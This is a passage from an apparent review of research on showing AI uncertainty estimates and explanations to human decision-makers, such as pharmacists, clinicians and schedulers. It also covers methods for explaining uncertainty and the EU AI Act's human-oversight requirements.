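Pharmacists checking pills have more expertise to draw on when using a model than amateurs guessing incomes do. *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised crossover trial with 30 pharmacists on a task they do every day. They compared a photograph of the pills in a filled bottle with a reference picture and accepted or rejected the bottle. Each pharmacist did 100 checks alone and 100 with AI help.

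Half of the pharmacists got a checklist that showed whether the pills matched in imprint, colour, shape and score line. The other half also got a histogram of 50 predictions made with Monte Carlo dropout. A narrow green peak indicated high confidence, and a flat spread of colours indicated low confidence.

The real model was right 98 percent of the time, but the researchers picked enough of its mistakes to lower its accuracy in the study to 79 percent. They describe the other 21 percent as wrong advice, but the advice was wrong in only 18 of those 21 tasks. In the remaining three, the AI misidentified the pills but still correctly advised rejecting them.

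| Situation | Tasks per 100 | Correct alone | Correct with checklist | Correct with checklist and histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong pills, AI advises rejecting | 22 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Right pills, AI advises accepting | 60 | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Wrong pills, AI advises accepting | 2 | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Right pills, AI advises rejecting | 16 | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |

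The pharmacists working alone received no advice, so their column has one figure for wrong pills and one for right pills. They also checked a different set of pictures, so comparing them with the AI groups is less reliable than comparing the two AI groups with each other.

Lester and colleagues conclude that showing uncertainty protected pharmacists against advice to dispense the wrong drug, citing the 83.3 and 76.7 percent in the third row. Each group had 15 pharmacists who did two such tasks, so those percentages represent 25 and 23 correct decisions out of 30, a difference of only two. The last row is better evidence because it covers 240 decisions per group. Wrong advice to reject pills led pharmacists in both groups to reject some they would normally have accepted, which is automation bias, and the histogram somewhat reduced these errors.

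Overall accuracy was slightly higher with the checklist alone, at 94.2 percent compared with 93.1 percent with the histogram and 91.3 percent without AI. But these totals count both kinds of mistake equally. Multiplying each error rate by the number of tasks separates them:

| Mistakes per 100 tasks | Alone | Checklist | Checklist and histogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong pills accepted | 4.5 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
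| Right pills rejected | 4.1 | 3.5 | 5.7 |

The histogram prevented about one more dispensing error per 100 tasks and caused about two more needless rejections. Most people would accept that tradeoff, since a needless rejection leads to a second look and a wrong drug can put someone in hospital. The tradeoff would be worse in a real pharmacy, where far fewer than 24 bottles in 100 hold the wrong pills. When the AI correctly approved a bottle, pharmacists with the histogram rejected it 5.9 percent of the time, compared with 0.8 percent for the other pharmacists. At a typical US community pharmacy, which fills about 1,215 prescriptions a week, that difference would mean around 60 extra rechecks weekly.

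Pharmacists with the histogram were also faster than those with the checklist. When the AI correctly advised rejection, the histogram group took 5.4 seconds on average and the checklist group took 6.3. When it wrongly advised rejection, the times were 7.6 and 9.3 seconds. The histogram group was faster than when unaided in every situation except this one, while the checklist did not save time in any situation.

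In a companion paper, *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*, Tsai, Kim and colleagues (2025) used webcams to track where the same pharmacists looked. With the histogram, they looked longer at the photograph of the filled bottle, for a median of 0.92 seconds compared with 0.80 for the checklist group. Tsai and colleagues interpret this as extra mental work and prefer the simpler display, but it could equally be people going back to the evidence, as the designers wanted. The tracker recorded less than two seconds of steady looking in decisions that took five seconds or more, so it can't explain how the same people looked longer but decided sooner.

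The last thing pharmacists looked at also changed. Without AI, they looked last at the photograph of the filled bottle in 66 percent of tasks. This fell to 48 percent with the checklist and to 24 percent with the histogram, because they looked at the histogram last in half of those tasks.

### Doctors and what the studies measured

In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a coloured overlay that marks where their model is unsure. The model outlines infected areas on MRI scans of the spine. Nine physicians each reviewed 30 scans, half with the outline alone and half with the overlay as well.

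With the overlay, the physicians' average trust in the outlines rose from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale, and their average time per scan fell from 45 to 39 seconds. Junior doctors' trust rose most. Duan and colleagues present this as a benefit, but they did not measure whether the physicians accepted the good outlines and caught the bad ones. They deliberately chose a third of the scans from those the model outlined worst. A useful overlay should have lowered trust in these, but we can't tell whether it did from an average over all 30 scans. The physicians also rated the outlines' quality higher with the overlay, though the same model had drawn them all. They may have trusted the outlines more and worked faster because the overlay improved their judgment, or only because it looked reassuring.

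In *Development of an artificial intelligence bacteremia prediction model* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2023), 20 emergency physicians estimated the risk that past patients had bacteria in their blood, first alone and then with a model's estimate and its 95 percent interval. Their accuracy, measured by AUROC, rose from 0.64 to 0.70 with the model. Most of the gain came when the physician was unsure, where AUROC rose from 0.61 to 0.69. The gain was also larger when the model's uncertainty was low.

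This matches the Edinburgh pattern, with professionals and a real medical problem. However, every physician saw the interval, so the study can't separate the interval's effect from the estimate's. The model alone scored 0.77, better than the physicians did with its help.

There is little good evidence from medicine. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 clinicians each, and only two tested showing clinicians the model's certainty. In one, showing it improved diagnoses overall, but performance fell when the displayed certainty was high. In the other, explaining low-certainty advice helped experts but not other clinicians.

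Researchers have studied explanations far more than confidence estimates, but the results are no clearer. Of the 13 studies that measured the effect of explanations on performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found harm. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. Jackson and colleagues suggest that researchers should study whether clinicians trust the AI when trust is warranted, instead of trying to raise trust.

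### When a warning can help

A warning helps only if the person who receives it can do better than the model on that case. In the bacteria study, physicians did worse than the model on the 415 patients for whom its predictions were uncertain. The model's AUROC was 0.62, compared with 0.57 for physicians alone and 0.59 after they saw its estimate. Flagging these patients for the physician accurately reports the model's uncertainty, but a blood test would help more because the cases were hard for both. Even when the operator has information the model lacks, a simple rule for combining their judgments can lose it, as the no-free-lunch theorem showed.

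People who get many false alarms learn to dismiss warnings, which safety researchers call alarm fatigue. In the spinal study, about 29 percent of the outlines flagged as unreliable were in fact reliable. Duan and colleagues consider this acceptable, and it is for their test set, where their figures imply that more than a third of all outlines were unreliable. If only 3 percent were unreliable, the same cutoff would flag about 223 of every 1,000 scans, and 198 of those flags would be false alarms.

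A higher cutoff produces fewer false alarms but more missed failures. When Duan and colleagues raised their cutoff from 0.52 to 0.60, the share of flags that were correct rose from 71 to 79 percent, but the share of unreliable outlines flagged fell from 84 to 76 percent.

None of these experiments lasted long enough to show whether people eventually start to ignore the flags. The pharmacists finished in about an hour, and only one of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed examined how clinicians' decisions changed over time.

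Unflagged cases are also a concern. In the spinal study, about one unflagged outline in ten was unreliable, yet Duan and colleagues propose sending unflagged scans straight to automated measurement and surgical planning. When a display prompts people to check some cases, it also gives them a reason to skip the others, so they may pay less attention to errors the model makes with high confidence than they would with no display. Jackson and colleagues report one study in which performance dropped when stated certainty was high, as one would expect if clinicians were checking those cases less.

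Designers can make people commit to an answer before they see the model's, as the German screening study did with its safety net. This protects independent judgment, but it may also make people less willing to change their minds. Lester and colleagues cite a study in which veterinary radiologists who saw the AI's advice after their own reading trusted it and agreed with it less, whether it was right or wrong. One study in Jackson and colleagues' review found better results when the advice came first. The best order probably depends on whether the person or the model is more often right.

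### Numbers, bands, words and sets

A display can fail because people misread it. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, tested a planning tool with 16 hospital staff, 12 of whom planned shifts as part of their job. The tool forecast how many nurses a ward would need each day. A dark line showed the most likely number, and a lighter band around it showed the range that would contain the true number 95 percent of the time. A button next to the chart explained that a wider band meant a less certain forecast.

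The staff scored 0.38, on a scale where 1 is perfect, at identifying the days when the forecast of care demand was least uncertain. They scored 0.31 at identifying the days when the forecast of absences was most uncertain. When the tool also showed how earlier forecasts had turned out, the score for absences rose to 0.50, but the score for care demand fell to 0.28. The same staff scored at least 0.94 at finding the days that the tool marked as needing action.

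The band also lowered their confidence in their decisions, from 5.0 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale. Some loss of confidence is healthy when forecasts are doubtful, but people who can't tell which days are uncertain are likely to lose confidence in the good forecasts too.

Explanations did no better in this study. The staff accepted an average of 4.4 of six suggested shift changes when they saw no explanation and 4.5 when they saw one. With explanations on the screen, they spent more of their time looking at the advice and less looking at the shift plan, where they could have checked the advice.

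The success of the action marker suggests that a traffic light would be easier to read than a band, although the marker showed staffing problems and not uncertainty. But simple signals leave out information. If green means a confidence above 0.8, the operator can't tell a prediction at 0.81, which is nearly amber, from one at 0.99. Whoever sets the cutoffs makes much of the operator's decision in advance, which may be for the best if that person has weighed the consequences of each mistake.

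Stating uncertainty as a frequency, such as 9 cases in 10, may work better than stating it as a percentage. In an experiment on skin cancer screening cited by Rollwagen and colleagues, Cao and others found that people adjusted their reliance on a model more appropriately when it used frequencies.

Verbal expressions of uncertainty are easy to read but vague, and a general statement of doubt can discourage people from following good advice as well as bad. According to Poelitz and colleagues, Kim and others compared confident answers with answers that began with phrases such as "I'm not sure". The hedged answers made people less confident and less likely to agree, but did not improve people's accuracy.

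Conformal prediction sets list more possible answers when the model is less sure. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024), Cresswell and colleagues report a randomised trial in which people got either conformal sets or fixed-size sets that contained the true answer equally often. People were more accurate with the conformal sets, so the varying size must have helped, either by signalling doubt or by leaving fewer wrong answers to consider in the easy cases.

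A fixed-size set is a fairly weak baseline, though. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) also compared conformal sets with the model's single best guess. On easy images, people shown the sets did no better, and sometimes worse. The sets helped most on images unlike the training data, especially when the sets were small. In an experiment with 2,751 people, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez found that participants did better when they had to choose from the set than when they could go outside it. That restriction would worry a specialist who knows the right diagnosis but can't choose it because the set leaves it out.

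### Advice from language models

A language model can give reasons for its answer in ordinary sentences. Unlike feature attributions, these reasons may reveal little about how the model reached the answer, but a reader can sometimes check them. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested whether such explanations change the older pattern.

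In a first study, 27 people solved visual puzzles in which one panel of a pattern was missing. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37 to 50 percent after they saw the answer and was 49 percent after the explanation. Their confidence held steady after the answer and rose after the explanation.

A second study gave 80 people the AI's answers to similar puzzles in one of four formats, 20 people per format: the answer alone, a written explanation, a heatmap or a list of probabilities. Another 20 people worked alone and got 25 percent right. Those with AI help got between 54 and 61 percent right, with no significant difference between formats. People shown probabilities corrected 38 percent of the AI's mistakes, compared with 16 percent for people shown written explanations. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and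 the explanations and probabilities came from different models, so the format may not have caused it.

These results are mostly as expected from the 2020 and 2021 experiments, but the results on the LSAT questions were different. Eighty people each answered ten questions with advice from ChatGPT-5. The researchers chose questions that the AI answered correctly 60% of the time.

| What came with the AI's answer | Accuracy | Followed it when right | Corrected it when wrong |
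|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| An expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| The AI's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

People shown the AI's own explanations scored 25 points higher than people shown probabilities. They were the only group to outscore the AI, and the other three would have scored higher by copying all its answers. The explanations also helped people reject wrong answers, which explanations in earlier work had mostly failed to do. This is likely because everything needed to solve an LSAT question is on the page, so readers can check each step of the argument against the text. A loan officer shown a list of weighted features has no similar argument to check.

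The size of the advantage is uncertain because each format had only 20 people. Cohen and colleagues also report the same test statistic for accuracy and for corrected mistakes, which is probably a copying error. Even the best group failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors.

Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, watched 23 experienced quiz players compete in teams, each with two AI teammates. On one type of question, a team agreed on an answer, saw both AIs' answers with confidence scores and explanations, and settled on a final answer. The teams' accuracy rose from 43 percent to 82 percent with the advice, while a randomly chosen AI was right 59 percent of the time.

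Teams rarely revised an answer because of the AIs' confidence scores. A researcher used video recordings to note what each team mentioned when it revised an answer. Teams based 2.2 percent of their revisions on the scores, and about half of those revisions were right. One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One AI answered carbon with 93 percent confidence, and the other correctly answered nitrogen with 87 percent. Different developers had built the 16 AIs in the tournament, so nobody had made their scores comparable.

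Agreement influenced the teams much more. When one AI backed a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the other AI's correct answer 64.5 percent of the time, so a second opinion can do harm when it repeats the operator's mistake.

The players did learn from experience. In another part of the game, eight of the nine teams gained points by barring an AI from answering, although they usually acted later than was best. Gor and colleagues did not assign the displays at random, so their results show which cues the players used but not what a better confidence score would have achieved.

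Poelitz and colleagues had 210 people judge recorded games in which a person described a puzzle piece and an AI picked one from 24, often the wrong one. When participants had the AI's usual message but couldn't see its board, they accepted 78 percent of the wrong pieces and could not tell right moves from wrong ones. The researchers then added a precise description of the chosen piece and, on moves they knew were wrong, a phrase expressing doubt. Acceptance of wrong pieces fell to 36 percent, while people still accepted 74 percent of the right ones.

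Deployed AI systems have no labels showing which of their moves are wrong, so in a further condition Poelitz and colleagues placed the same phrase expressing doubt wherever the AI's own uncertainty was high. That uncertainty separated wrong moves from right ones with an AUROC of only about 0.55, so the phrase appeared on both at nearly the same rate. People still deferred to the expressed doubt, and their decisions did not improve.

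## Explaining uncertainty and measuring the reliability of explanations

A radiologist who receives a flagged scan knows that the model's prediction was uncertain, but not why. Some researchers have tried to provide the reason by explaining the uncertainty estimate, much as SHAP and LIME explain a prediction. Others have estimated how uncertain an explanation is, or used the model's uncertainty to decide whether an explanation is worth computing.

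### The smallest change that would make a model sure

*Getting a CLUE* (Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues, 2020) adapts counterfactual explanations to uncertainty. The method searches for a similar input on which the model's prediction would have low uncertainty, whatever that prediction is.

A program that can change an image's pixels freely may lower the uncertainty by adding what looks like random noise, which explains nothing. CLUE avoids this with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input into a short code and rebuilds the input from that code. The autoencoder has learned from real cases, so the cases it rebuilds usually look real. The method has five steps:

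1. Compress the uncertain case into a code.
2. Rebuild a case from the code and run the model on it.
3. Add the model's uncertainty about the rebuilt case to a penalty for its distance from the original.
4. Adjust the code slightly to reduce this total and go back to step 2, for at most 35 rounds.
5. Highlight the features that differ between the original and the final version.

Suppose a scan has an entropy of 1 bit, and the search comes across these versions of it.

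| Version | Uncertainty | Distance penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scan | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Patch has a smooth edge | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| Patch has a smooth edge and the breast is less dense | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

CLUE would choose the second version and highlight the edge of the patch to show the radiologist where to look. She should not conclude that the edge really is smooth, because a version with a jagged edge might have made the model just as confident that the patch was cancer. Starting the search from slightly different codes can reveal such alternatives, and *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (2021) develops this into a method for producing a varied set of changes.

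The result also depends on the autoencoder. If the autoencoder is too small, it can't reproduce fine details, so some of the highlighted differences come from this loss of detail rather than the model's uncertainty.

Antorán and colleagues use CLUE only on uncertain cases, roughly the most uncertain 20 percent in their tests, and recommend ordinary feature attributions for the rest. An uncertain prediction may depend on chance details of training, such as the random starting weights, and an explanation of it would largely reflect those details.

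Graduate students in machine learning took a survey to test CLUE, with ten students for each version. For each question, they saw one case the model was unsure about and one it was sure about, then predicted whether it would be sure about a third. They were right 82 percent of the time when CLUE had generated the second case, 62 percent when a person had picked it or the program had drawn it at random, and 53 percent when it came from a simpler method that follows the gradient of the uncertainty. CLUE therefore helped the students predict when the model would be unsure. The survey did not test whether CLUE would help a loan officer decide which applications to refer.

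### Features that drive the doubt

A simpler approach is to apply an ordinary attribution method to the uncertainty estimate. *Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models* (2021) does this with the entropy of a classifier's output. For models that predict a number, Iversen, Witzke and colleagues, in *Identifying Drivers of Predictive Aleatoric Uncertainty*, add a second output that predicts the variance. They train the network to minimise

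log(variance) + (true value − prediction)² / variance

A large predicted variance reduces the second term when the error is large, but it always increases the first. The network therefore learns to predict a large variance only where its errors tend to be large. SHAP can then explain either output.

Suppose a model predicts how long patients will stay in hospital. Major surgery adds four days to the prediction. Living alone doesn't change the average stay but makes it harder to predict, because some of these patients leave early and others wait for a carer. The predicted variance is 9 for patients who live alone and 1 for everyone else. Half of the reference group had major surgery, and half of each surgical group live alone. For a patient with both features, the attributions are:

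| | Reference average | Major surgery | Lives alone | This patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted stay in days | 5 | +2 | 0 | 7 |
| Predicted variance | 5 | 0 | +4 | 9 |

The patient's surgery is the main influence on the prediction, but most of the uncertainty comes from the fact that the patient lives alone. A ward manager who saw only an explanation of the prediction would have no reason to ask whether anyone had arranged care at home, although the answer could remove much of the uncertainty.

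Iversen and colleagues built a similar test from pictures that each contained a white digit and a grey one. The correct answer was the white digit plus a random error, and the grey digit set the error's standard deviation. Most methods for explaining the variance correctly focused on the grey digit, but Integrated Gradients gave both digits similar weight. In a test on tabular data with 75 features, five features affected only the size of the random error. SHAP ranked those five highest when applied to the variance, but did not detect them when applied to the prediction. CLUE found most of them in the most uncertain cases and did little better than chance on the others. On a data set of only 1,599 red wines, no method's explanations were measurably faithful, which is discouraging for hospitals with few records.

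These tests concerned aleatoric uncertainty. To explain disagreement within an ensemble, *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects* (2024) compares the attributions from each member. If the attributions add up to the score and every member has the same reference average, then

variance of the scores = Σ variance(φⱼ) + 2 Σ covariance(φᵢ, φⱼ)

The second sum runs over pairs of features, which can add to the uncertainty or cancel part of it.

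The patient with the breast implant shows why this is useful. The deployed model gives her implant an attribution of 0, but in the five retrained copies its attributions, in log-odds, are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, a variance of 2. Every other feature has the same attribution in all five copies, so the implant accounts for all of their disagreement even though it contributes nothing to the deployed model's prediction.

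Attributions for a prediction and for its uncertainty can point to the same feature. In *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that relies on size to predict house prices. For an unusually large house, size would be the main reason for both the prediction and the uncertainty about it.

Schiller and colleagues also found that the results depend heavily on the attribution method. They repeated the ensemble calculation on the same wines with different random seeds. With gradient-based methods, the feature rankings had a correlation of about 0.97 between runs. The correlation was about 0.12 with LIME and about 0.01 with a sampled version of SHAP. Both LIME and sampled SHAP use random samples, and the calculation counts the resulting noise as uncertainty about the wine. These two methods spread the uncertainty almost evenly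 over the 11 features, so small random differences determined the order.

In another test, Schiller and colleagues set one feature of a wine to an extreme value, which should have moved that feature up the ranking. It usually moved up with the gradient-based methods and down with LIME and SHAP. In a similar test on images of digits, the altered patches moved down the ranking with every method.

### An interval around an attribution

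LIME draws its variants of a case at random, so a second run can give different coefficients. Slack and colleagues developed Bayesian versions of LIME and SHAP that give each attribution a credible interval, a range that probably contains the value being estimated. These versions replace the ordinary regression with a Bayesian one, which produces a distribution for every coefficient.

Suppose Bayesian LIME gives the dense patch a coefficient of 0.30 with a 95 percent interval from 0.10 to 0.50. Like the margin of error in an opinion poll, the interval shows where the coefficient would probably fall if LIME drew an unlimited number of variants. Drawing four times as many variants would roughly halve the interval's width. The interval doesn't measure how likely the diagnosis is to be wrong.

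Calibrated Explanations, a method by Löfström and colleagues, also uses patients with known diagnoses. For a cancer classifier, it works like this:

1. Add the new patient to a calibration set twice, once labelled as having cancer and once as not having it. Recalibrate the model's scores each time and read off her probability of cancer.
2. Treat the two results as an interval, such as 0.78 to 0.88, and combine them into a single probability, here 0.80.
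3. Replace one feature, such as the density of the patch, with other values from the calibration set and repeat the calculation. Suppose the probability falls to 0.30, with an interval from 0.16 to 0.36.
4. Subtract to get the feature's attribution, 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50. Its interval runs from 0.80 − 0.36 = 0.44 to 0.80 − 0.16 = 0.64.

This interval reflects how precisely the known diagnoses determine the probabilities. But the calibration uses only the model's score, so a patient with an implant and one without get the same interval if their scores match.

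An operator therefore has to know where an interval came from. For the implant, three methods would give very different ones.

| Source of the interval | Attribution of the implant | What would narrow the interval |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian SHAP | 0, with almost no width | more runs of the same model |
| Calibrated Explanations | 0, from −0.08 to 0.02 | more patients with known diagnoses |
| Five retrained copies | from −2 to 2 (log-odds) | records of patients with implants |

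The narrowest interval, from Bayesian SHAP, is the most misleading here. It correctly indicates high certainty that the deployed model ignores implants, but someone could easily read it as high certainty that implants are harmless. The size of an attribution is also a poor guide to its uncertainty. *Uncertainty in Additive Feature Attribution methods* (2023) compared four methods on two data sets and found no strong correlation between attribution size and uncertainty.

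### Deciding when to explain

Explanations can take much more computation than predictions. LIME may run a model 5,000 times to explain one case, while Monte Carlo dropout can estimate the uncertainty in 50 runs. Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026), in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, propose estimating epistemic uncertainty first. If it is above a cutoff, the system either withholds the explanation or uses a more thorough method. When it withholds explanations, the cost relative to explaining every case is

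cost = (runs per uncertainty estimate / runs per explanation) + share of cases explained

If the system explains half of the cases, the cost is 50/5,000 + 0.5 = 0.51, so it saves almost half of the computation.

The proposal depends on explanations being less reliable where epistemic uncertainty is high. Mikriukov and colleagues first tested this by adding more and more noise to their data. In nearly all settings, average uncertainty rose as the explanations changed more. This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because any quantity that rises steadily with noise would show the same correlation with changes in the explanations.

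In a second test, the researchers took 50 cases each with low, medium and high epistemic uncertainty from three data sets, added the same slight level of noise to all of them and recomputed the SHAP attributions. The order of the features changed least for low-uncertainty cases and by far the most for high-uncertainty cases.

They then measured how well a cutoff would work. They called an explanation stable if its feature ranking after they added noise had a correlation of at least 0.7 with the original ranking. The shares in the middle column follow from their results.

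| Data set | Stable among all explanations | Stable after withholding the most uncertain half |
|---|---|---|
| Wine quality | 64% | 74% |
| Types of bean | 81% | 99.6% |
| Varieties of rice | 88% | 100% |

The rule also discarded about 40 percent of the stable explanations. It worked least well on the wine data, where uncertainty varied less from case to case. With a neural network and LIME instead of a random forest and SHAP, withholding half of the wine explanations slightly lowered the average stability of the rest.

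The evidence on faithfulness is harder to interpret. When the researchers replaced the features that SHAP ranked highest with typical values, the score changed much more for cases with low uncertainty. They conclude that SHAP had identified the important features more faithfully in those cases. But a confident score can usually fall further, so it might have changed more whichever features they replaced. Replacing randomly chosen features in the same cases would have helped tell these two explanations apart.

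They also added columns of random numbers to the data and found that SHAP gave these more weight in uncertain cases. If the model relied on the random numbers in those cases, SHAP described it correctly. The results support using epistemic uncertainty to predict which explanations are unstable, but give weaker support for using it to predict which ones misdescribe the model.

This rule is useful to a clinic because it keeps the explanations of confident predictions, which can expose a bad reason that the confidence score hides, as in the asthma case. But the scans that lose their explanations are often the ones the clinic refers to a specialist, who would then see the difficult cases without attributions. When every case needs an explanation, Mikriukov and colleagues suggest using a more thorough method for the difficult ones, but they did not test whether it would explain them better.

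Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, also let the kind of uncertainty determine the kind of explanation:

- If epistemic uncertainty is high, withhold the explanation and report that the model lacks training on such cases.
- If only aleatoric uncertainty is high, show a counterfactual.
- If both are low, show feature attributions.

The reason for the second rule is that patients with different diagnoses have similar feature values where aleatoric uncertainty is high. A small change in those values is then enough to change the predicted diagnosis, while feature attributions are likely to be unstable.

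Zhu and colleagues tested these ideas on ten data sets with three ways of estimating uncertainty. When they estimated it from a case's nearest neighbours, cases with higher aleatoric uncertainty had closer counterfactuals on every data set, with correlations from −0.45 to −0.89. This correlation follows partly from the definitions, because the estimate is high when a case's neighbours have different labels, and the counterfactual is the nearest training case with a different label. When they used an ensemble and the entropy split, six of the ten correlations were between 0 and −0.3, and two were positive.

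Attributions tended to be less stable where aleatoric uncertainty was higher, though the correlations were often weak and some ran in the opposite direction. The method also depends on separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, which ensembles do unreliably. If all the members share a gap in what they learned, the operator may get a counterfactual when the system should have reported the gap.

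### An experiment on explanations of doubt

Sun's doctoral thesis at the University of Copenhagen, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), includes an experiment on whether explaining a model's uncertainty helps people more than explaining its answer. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), which Sun co-authored, reports the same experiment.

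The 208 participants each saw eight claims, for example that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. A language model judged each claim true or false and gave a certainty figure. Participants could open two documents the model had used as evidence. They then chose between using the model's verdict and doing more research, which is similar to an operator choosing whether to refer a case. The model was right about half of the claims.

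One group saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the certainty, and a third saw only the verdict and certainty restated. The certainty explanations came from a second method called CLUE, which is unrelated to the autoencoder. This method, described in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025), finds passages in the claim and evidence that agree or conflict, then has the language model explain how they affect its certainty. In that paper, human raters found these explanations more helpful than ones written without the selected passages.

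| | Restatement only | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| Opened all the evidence | 83% | 57% | 55% |

The type of explanation had no significant effect on how often people used the verdict (p = 0.164) or how well they told right verdicts from wrong ones. It also made no difference to their confidence or their trust in the system. People who saw the uncertainty explained accepted the fewest wrong verdicts but also the fewest right ones, so these differences, if real, mostly reflect general caution. The experiment had a 90 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect but could have missed a small one.

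The evidence may have made the explanations less important. Participants said they used it in 68 percent of their decisions, more than any other source of information. Those who saw either type of explanation were much less likely to open all the evidence. This saves time when the explanation is sound, but it also means they check less.

The uncertainty explanations were also hard to follow. The explanation for the windmill claim listed a sentence from the evidence as raising the model's certainty, then part of the same sentence as lowering it. One participant called some of the AI's output "very contradictory and confused".

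The certainty figures could also mislead people. The researchers calculated them from the entropy of the model's output, so they were not the probability that a verdict was right. For example, the model classified the windmill claim as false with 31 percent certainty, which people could misread as meaning that the claim was probably true.

### The cost of a fuller display

Combined displays have had little testing on people so far. Antorán and colleagues included 40 students in their main survey, and Warren and colleagues recruited 208 crowdworkers. Iversen, Schiller, Mikriukov, Zhu and their colleagues ran only computational tests. Schiller and colleagues measured four properties from a list of twelve that a good explanation should have, leaving out others partly because measuring them requires users.

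A fuller display also takes longer to read. With ten features, an operator could face 42 numbers: a prediction, a confidence score, ten attributions, the two ends of ten intervals, and ten attributions of uncertainty. Radiologists in the German screening study spent little more than a minute on exams that the AI had not tagged as normal. In Papantonis and Belle's income experiment at Edinburgh, adding explanations to confidence scores improved people's understanding of the model but not their decisions.

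The case for combining the tools is stronger for developers, who have time to study the output and can act on it by collecting more data. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects* gives examples in which finding the features behind the uncertainty helped improve the training data and produce a more accurate model. A specialist with a referred case may also benefit from knowing which feature to check.

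## What European law asks of explanation, accuracy and oversight

The European Union's AI Act divides most of its duties for high-risk systems between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. In the running example, the deployer is the clinic where the operator works. Providers must declare how accurate their systems are and enable people to oversee them. The articles that set these duties mention tools for interpreting outputs, but not uncertainty estimates.

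### Which systems are high-risk, and from when

Some systems are high-risk because of what people use them for. Annex III of the Act lists these uses, in fields including biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. A bank's model for judging whether a person can repay a loan falls under this annex.

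Other systems are high-risk because they are regulated products or safety components of such products, and the law on those products requires an outside body to assess them. Annex I lists these laws, which cover toys, lifts, medical devices and other products. The breast scan model would normally count as a medical device and so come under Annex I.

The duties do not apply yet. For Annex III systems, they were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to the leasing association Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the Act, took effect six days earlier and postponed them. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 113* page is the source for the new dates in the first two rows below, and its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page is the source for the rules on older systems.

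| System | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
| Annex III, such as credit scoring | from 2 December 2027 |
| Annex I, such as medical devices | from 2 August 2028 |
| Already on the market before the duties start | only if its design changes significantly afterwards |
| Intended for public authorities, including older systems | by 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The rule in the third row leaves a large gap. A bank that buys a credit model in November 2027 and never significantly changes the model's design could keep using it without these duties applying.

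The rules for Annex I products may also change before they take effect. The Omnibus lets the European Commission limit specific requirements where the law on a product already protects people at least as well, and the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which ones. The law firm Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* points out that machinery has already left the main high-risk regime, although medical devices remain in it.

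Providers and deployers already have a related duty to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, though the amended text does not require them to guarantee any particular level. Teaching operators what a confidence score means would be a sensible measure, given how badly the hospital planners read their uncertainty bands.

### What an overseer must be able to do

Article 14 covers human oversight. Its fourth paragraph lists what providers must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate" (European Commission, *Article 14*). The first two columns below summarise the law, and the third is a judgement about which tools fit. Of these tools, the Act requires only a "stop" button or similar procedure by name.

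| Point | The overseer must be able to | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | understand the system's capacities and limits, and detect unexpected performance | test results, random audits, warnings about unfamiliar cases |
| (b) | stay aware of automation bias | training, practice with planted errors |
| (c) | interpret the output correctly | an explanation of what drove it, calibrated confidence |
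| (d) | disregard, override or reverse an output | an uncertainty estimate, plus the time and authority to act |
| (e) | intervene or stop the system | a stop control, monitoring that shows when to use it |

For point (a), an uncertainty estimate can flag an unusual case, and an explanation can expose a fault such as a model's reliance on a hospital tag. But neither reliably detects a fall in accuracy after a clinic changes its scanner, so the clinic also needs audits.

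Point (b) requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, which is a weaker requirement than enabling them to resist it. People can know about the bias and still accept wrong advice, and the article sets no limit on how often they may do so.

Only point (c) mentions a technical aid to understanding. Overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly, "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available". Feature attributions are an obvious candidate, but "for example" allows others, and the point does not require providers to supply attributions.

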